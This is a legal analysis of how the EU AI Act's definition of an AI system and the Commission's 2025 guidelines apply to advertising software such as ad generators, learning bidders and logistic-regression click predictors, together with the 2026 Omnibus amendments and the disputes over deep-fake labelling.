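The main official aid to interpreting the final definition is the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published the guidelines on 6 February, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025). They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, a company that follows them has a reasonable answer if a regulator asks why it did not treat its software as AI.

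The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements: operation by machine, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. Most exclude very little. Software has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that nobody specified exactly, even when a person types in the data. A system does not have to have every element throughout its life.

Nearly everything therefore depends on inference, which the Commission looks for mainly in how developers built the system. Machine learning counts, and so do logic- and knowledge-based approaches. But the guidelines also place four kinds of system outside the definition:

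- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation (paragraphs 42 to 45), such as a learned model that speeds up a physics simulation.
- Basic data processing (46 and 47), which follows fixed instructions that people wrote. Database filters and ordinary spreadsheets are examples.
- Classical heuristics (48), which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer without learning from data.
- Simple prediction systems (49 to 51), whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. One example forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

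### The generator, the bidder, the report and the cap

The ad generator is an AI system. Paragraph 38 covers deep learning, and paragraph 56 gives text, images and video from generative models as examples of "content".

The definition almost certainly covers the bidder that learns from its results too. Paragraph 37 covers reinforcement learning, and the bidder's offers are decisions in the sense of paragraph 58. A supplier probably could not rely on paragraph 44, which excludes a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. A bidder similarly predicts demand and allocates the advertiser's limited budget, but the Commission explains in paragraph 45 that it means adjustments that improve computational performance. A bidder that learns to pay more for some readers than for others has changed its decisions.

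Bidding software that doesn't learn is harder to classify. One example is the calculation that split €1,000 between two sites to get the most clicks. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which supports calling the calculation AI. But paragraph 46 excludes software that carries out fixed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling, and paragraph 48 excludes a chess program that uses minimax, although minimax is a search method. The calculation is probably outside the definition, since it applies a standard procedure to figures that people supplied, but a lawyer could cite the guidelines for either answer.

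Under the guidelines, a campaign report that shows only showings, clicks and cost per click falls outside the definition, which was in doubt in 2021. Paragraph 47 excludes a similar product, a sales dashboard that shows totals, averages and trends but does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote. If the supplier adds advice to the campaign report, its status depends on how that advice is produced. A fixed instruction to flag any site with a click rate below 0.1% leaves the report outside the definition, but a model that has learned which sites to drop would probably bring it inside.

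Paragraph 46 excludes the frequency cap from the definition because the cap executes a rule that a person set. It also excludes a database search for all customers who bought a certain product in the last month, which an advertiser might use to choose who sees an ad. Software that groups customers by patterns it has found itself, and then looks for strangers who resemble them, uses the unsupervised learning described in paragraph 35. Two audience lists that look the same to an advertiser can therefore have a different legal status because of how the software made them.

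### The click predictor and logistic regression

Up to paragraph 42, the click predictor seems clearly covered by the definition. In paragraph 33, the Commission explains supervised learning with the example of a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". The click predictor learns in the same way from past showings of ads, labelled "clicked" or "not clicked".

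Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, and systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The predictor in the shoe campaign is a logistic regression, one of the methods the paragraph names.

Read strictly, the Commission's sentence on regression does not exclude a click predictor. The sentence excludes software that makes old methods faster and gives regression as an example of an old method, but a click predictor does not make regression faster. The Commission's examples fit this reading, since they include learned shortcuts for heavy computation, such as approximating cloud physics in a weather forecast. But the reason given next suggests that regression itself is excluded. The Commission writes that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing",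 which makes more sense if the models are the regressions themselves. It adds that many years of established use may be a sign of basic processing, and regression has been in use for many years.

Under most published interpretations, the exclusion covers regression itself. Bertuzzi reported it that way on the day of publication. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report did the same in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), adding that the effect could be large because lenders often use regression to assess credit risk. The paper *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) also treats linear and logistic regression as the Commission's explicit examples of non-AI systems.

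The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected at once, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, published on 7 February 2025, that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition.

ICCL's conclusion is legally more convincing. Under recital 12, a model that can infer goes beyond basic data processing, yet the Commission accepts that these models infer and still holds that they don't go beyond it. Paragraph 42 also conflicts with paragraph 46. Under paragraph 46, basic data processing involves no learning at any stage of a system's life, but the predictor learned all its weights. Long use is also a poor test, because paragraph 39 counts early medical expert systems as AI, and those are decades old.

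The consultancy Conclusion complained more generally, in *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, that the Commission seems to suggest that machine learning automatically makes a system AI, but then excludes some machine learning. Linklaters would have preferred a working presumption that, for now, only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. The definition would then have covered the predictor.

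A supplier could also invoke the exclusion for simple prediction, but that argument is weaker. Paragraph 49 would exclude a tool that forecast the campaign's average click rate of 0.2% for every showing. The predictor varies its forecast by reader. With the weights used earlier, it gives about 0.25% for a daytime reader who has never visited the shop and 1.3% for an evening reader who has. But the Commission does not define a "basic statistical learning rule", and some statisticians would say that logistic regression is one.

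*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, reports that practitioners and regulators remain unsure, despite the guidelines, whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. Industry representatives had repeatedly questioned this during the Commission's consultation on the definition. Poland and the Czech Republic failed to get regression excluded from the Act during negotiations. If the common reading of paragraph 42 is right, industry later got this exclusion through the guidelines, which are not binding.

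The exclusion in paragraph 42 is narrower in practice than it sounds. It does not cover a predictor built on a deep neural network. It most likely does not cover a regression inside a larger product that also learns how to bid, because the Commission wants each system assessed on its own architecture and functions. The doubt about whether the exclusion applies mainly concerns suppliers that sell regression scores as a separate product.

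### What an AI system's owner has to do

The EU amended the Act in 2026, changing its timetable but not Article 3(1). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed one existing definition in Article 3, that of a safety component, and added two about company size. The European Commission had said in its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that the amendments would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates. The new law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

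| Rule | Advertising software it affects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | every AI system | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | every AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | mainly generators and chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | generators | 2 December 2026 |
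| High-risk duties for listed uses | targeted job ads, election influence | 2 December 2027 |

Because of the literacy rule, the definition now matters a little even in a shoe campaign. Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Commission had proposed to move this task to itself and the member states, but Parliament and the Council kept a lighter duty on companies, which don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The duty applies to a retailer whose bidding software learns, but not to one that uses only a frequency cap. The Commission therefore slightly overstates in paragraph 63 when it says that the vast majority of AI systems carry no regulatory requirements.

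The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Persuasion alone does not meet that test, and Recital 29 keeps Parliament's reassurance about lawful advertising. A generator that writes a different shoe ad for each reader is very unlikely to break the ban, but one that writes messages posing as each reader's bank to sell a worthless investment very likely would break it.

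The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such images are foreseeable and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. Clothing retailers can still offer virtual try-on tools that expose no intimate parts, an example the preamble gives of what remains allowed.

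Article 50 mostly concerns the generator, whose provider must mark text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The deployer, the final Act's term for an organisation that uses a system, must visibly label any deep fake. A deep fake is AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include subjects that could plausibly exist. A generated celebrity promoting a product is therefore a deep fake, but mice arguing about cheese in a cheese advertisement are not.

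Whoever controls the use of the AI is responsible. If an agency decides whether and how to use a generator, the agency is the deployer, not the brand that ordered the ad. A publisher or platform that only carries somebody else's ad isn't a deployer either, though the Commission encourages such companies to preserve the marks. Ordinary ad copy needs no visible label unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Even then, it needs no label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

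Fines for breaching the AI Act's transparency duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The duties don't apply to the bidding and prediction software, because it doesn't interact with people or generate content.

The heaviest duties still apply to software used in recruitment. According to IAPP, Nathalie Laneret of the ad tech company Criteo told a 2024 conference that targeted job advertisements were the only advertising use on the high-risk list, but the final Act also lists systems intended to influence how people vote, which Parliament had added. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as software that targets job ads at individuals usually does.

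The Omnibus postponed these duties by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also confirmed the exemption for older products, so a supplier that starts selling a job-ad bidder before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model until it significantly changes the design.

The uncertainty about regression could also do real harm in job advertising. Suppose two suppliers train on the same records, in which men under 40 click on a vacancy most often. One uses a neural network and the other a logistic regression, and both end up showing the vacancy mainly to men under 40. On the common reading of paragraph 42, only the supplier with the neural network would have to manage its data and test its system under the high-risk rules. Supporters of a broad definition had feared a similar loophole, in which companies would switch to hand-written rules, but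 switching to a simpler kind of learning would lose less accuracy. A company that did so would be taking a risk, because a court could reject the Commission's reading and find that the company had sold a high-risk system without an assessment.

### IAB Europe's statements and the dispute over labels

Since 2024, IAB Europe's published statements have focused more on how the EU applies its rules than on how it defines AI. In June 2024, *Towards an Inclusive, Safe, and Innovative Digital Europe* asked the incoming EU institutions to implement existing rules before writing new ones. It mentions the AI Act only in a footnote listing laws. A year later, IAB Europe (2025) summarised its advice on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan for wider use of AI. IAB Europe wanted proportionate rules, closer alignment with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and practical compliance tools.

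A white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Europe's Digital Advertising Frontier*, followed in July 2025. Google, Meta, Criteo and BVDW were among the members who contributed to it (Wakefield, 2025). The paper describes AI systems as ranging from rule-based expert systems to deep learning, a much wider range than the self-learning systems BVDW had wanted the law to cover in 2021. Its history of AI in advertising begins with the statistical models that priced individual ad spaces in the early 2010s, so the click predictor would count as AI. But the paper was written to promote the industry's use of AI, and its description is not a statement of IAB Europe's legal position on Article 3(1).

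The white paper also places most digital advertising largely outside the Act's immediate scope because it is not high-risk. This describes the burden fairly but is legally imprecise, since the bans, the literacy rule and Article 50 apply to systems that are not high-risk. The paper criticises Article 50 more directly than any other part of the Act. It warns that people may stop noticing labels if they see too many, or may assume that anything without a label is true. It also argues that labels may be unnecessary in advertising, where AI-generated content is often clearly fictional and under human supervision.

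How advertising software is labelled affects a large part of the business. In a survey that IAB Europe (2025) released in September, 85% of companies reported using AI-based tools for marketing, most often for targeting (64%) and content generation (61%). It is unclear from the release whether the 64% refers to all respondents or only to those using AI. If only to those using AI, about 54% of all respondents used it for targeting. The survey had nearly 100 responses, more than half of them in German, so it is weak evidence about Europe as a whole.

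On 18 June 2026, the retail association EuroCommerce, whose members include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. It wanted the definition of a deep fake to exclude AI-generated ads that were not intended to mislead, according to Reid (2026), in *AI-generated ads should be exempt from EU transparency rules, retail association says*. One of its examples was an image of a sofa in an AI-generated living room. EuroCommerce feared that retailers would otherwise have to label so many images that the labels would lose their value. A narrower definition of AI would not have helped them, because every version covers image generators.

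The final guidelines came out a month later and gave retailers part of what they wanted. The Commission accepts ads that show a real product against an AI-generated background if they are unlikely to mislead people about the product, so the sofa in its AI-generated living room probably needs no label. But the Commission rejected intention as the test, so an image that makes the sofa look better than it is can be a deep fake even if the retailer meant no harm. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the final version extended the draft's concept of a deep fake to digital replicas and to subjects that could plausibly exist. The inclusion of digital replicas matters to H&M and Zara, which already use AI-generated clones of their models, according to Reid.
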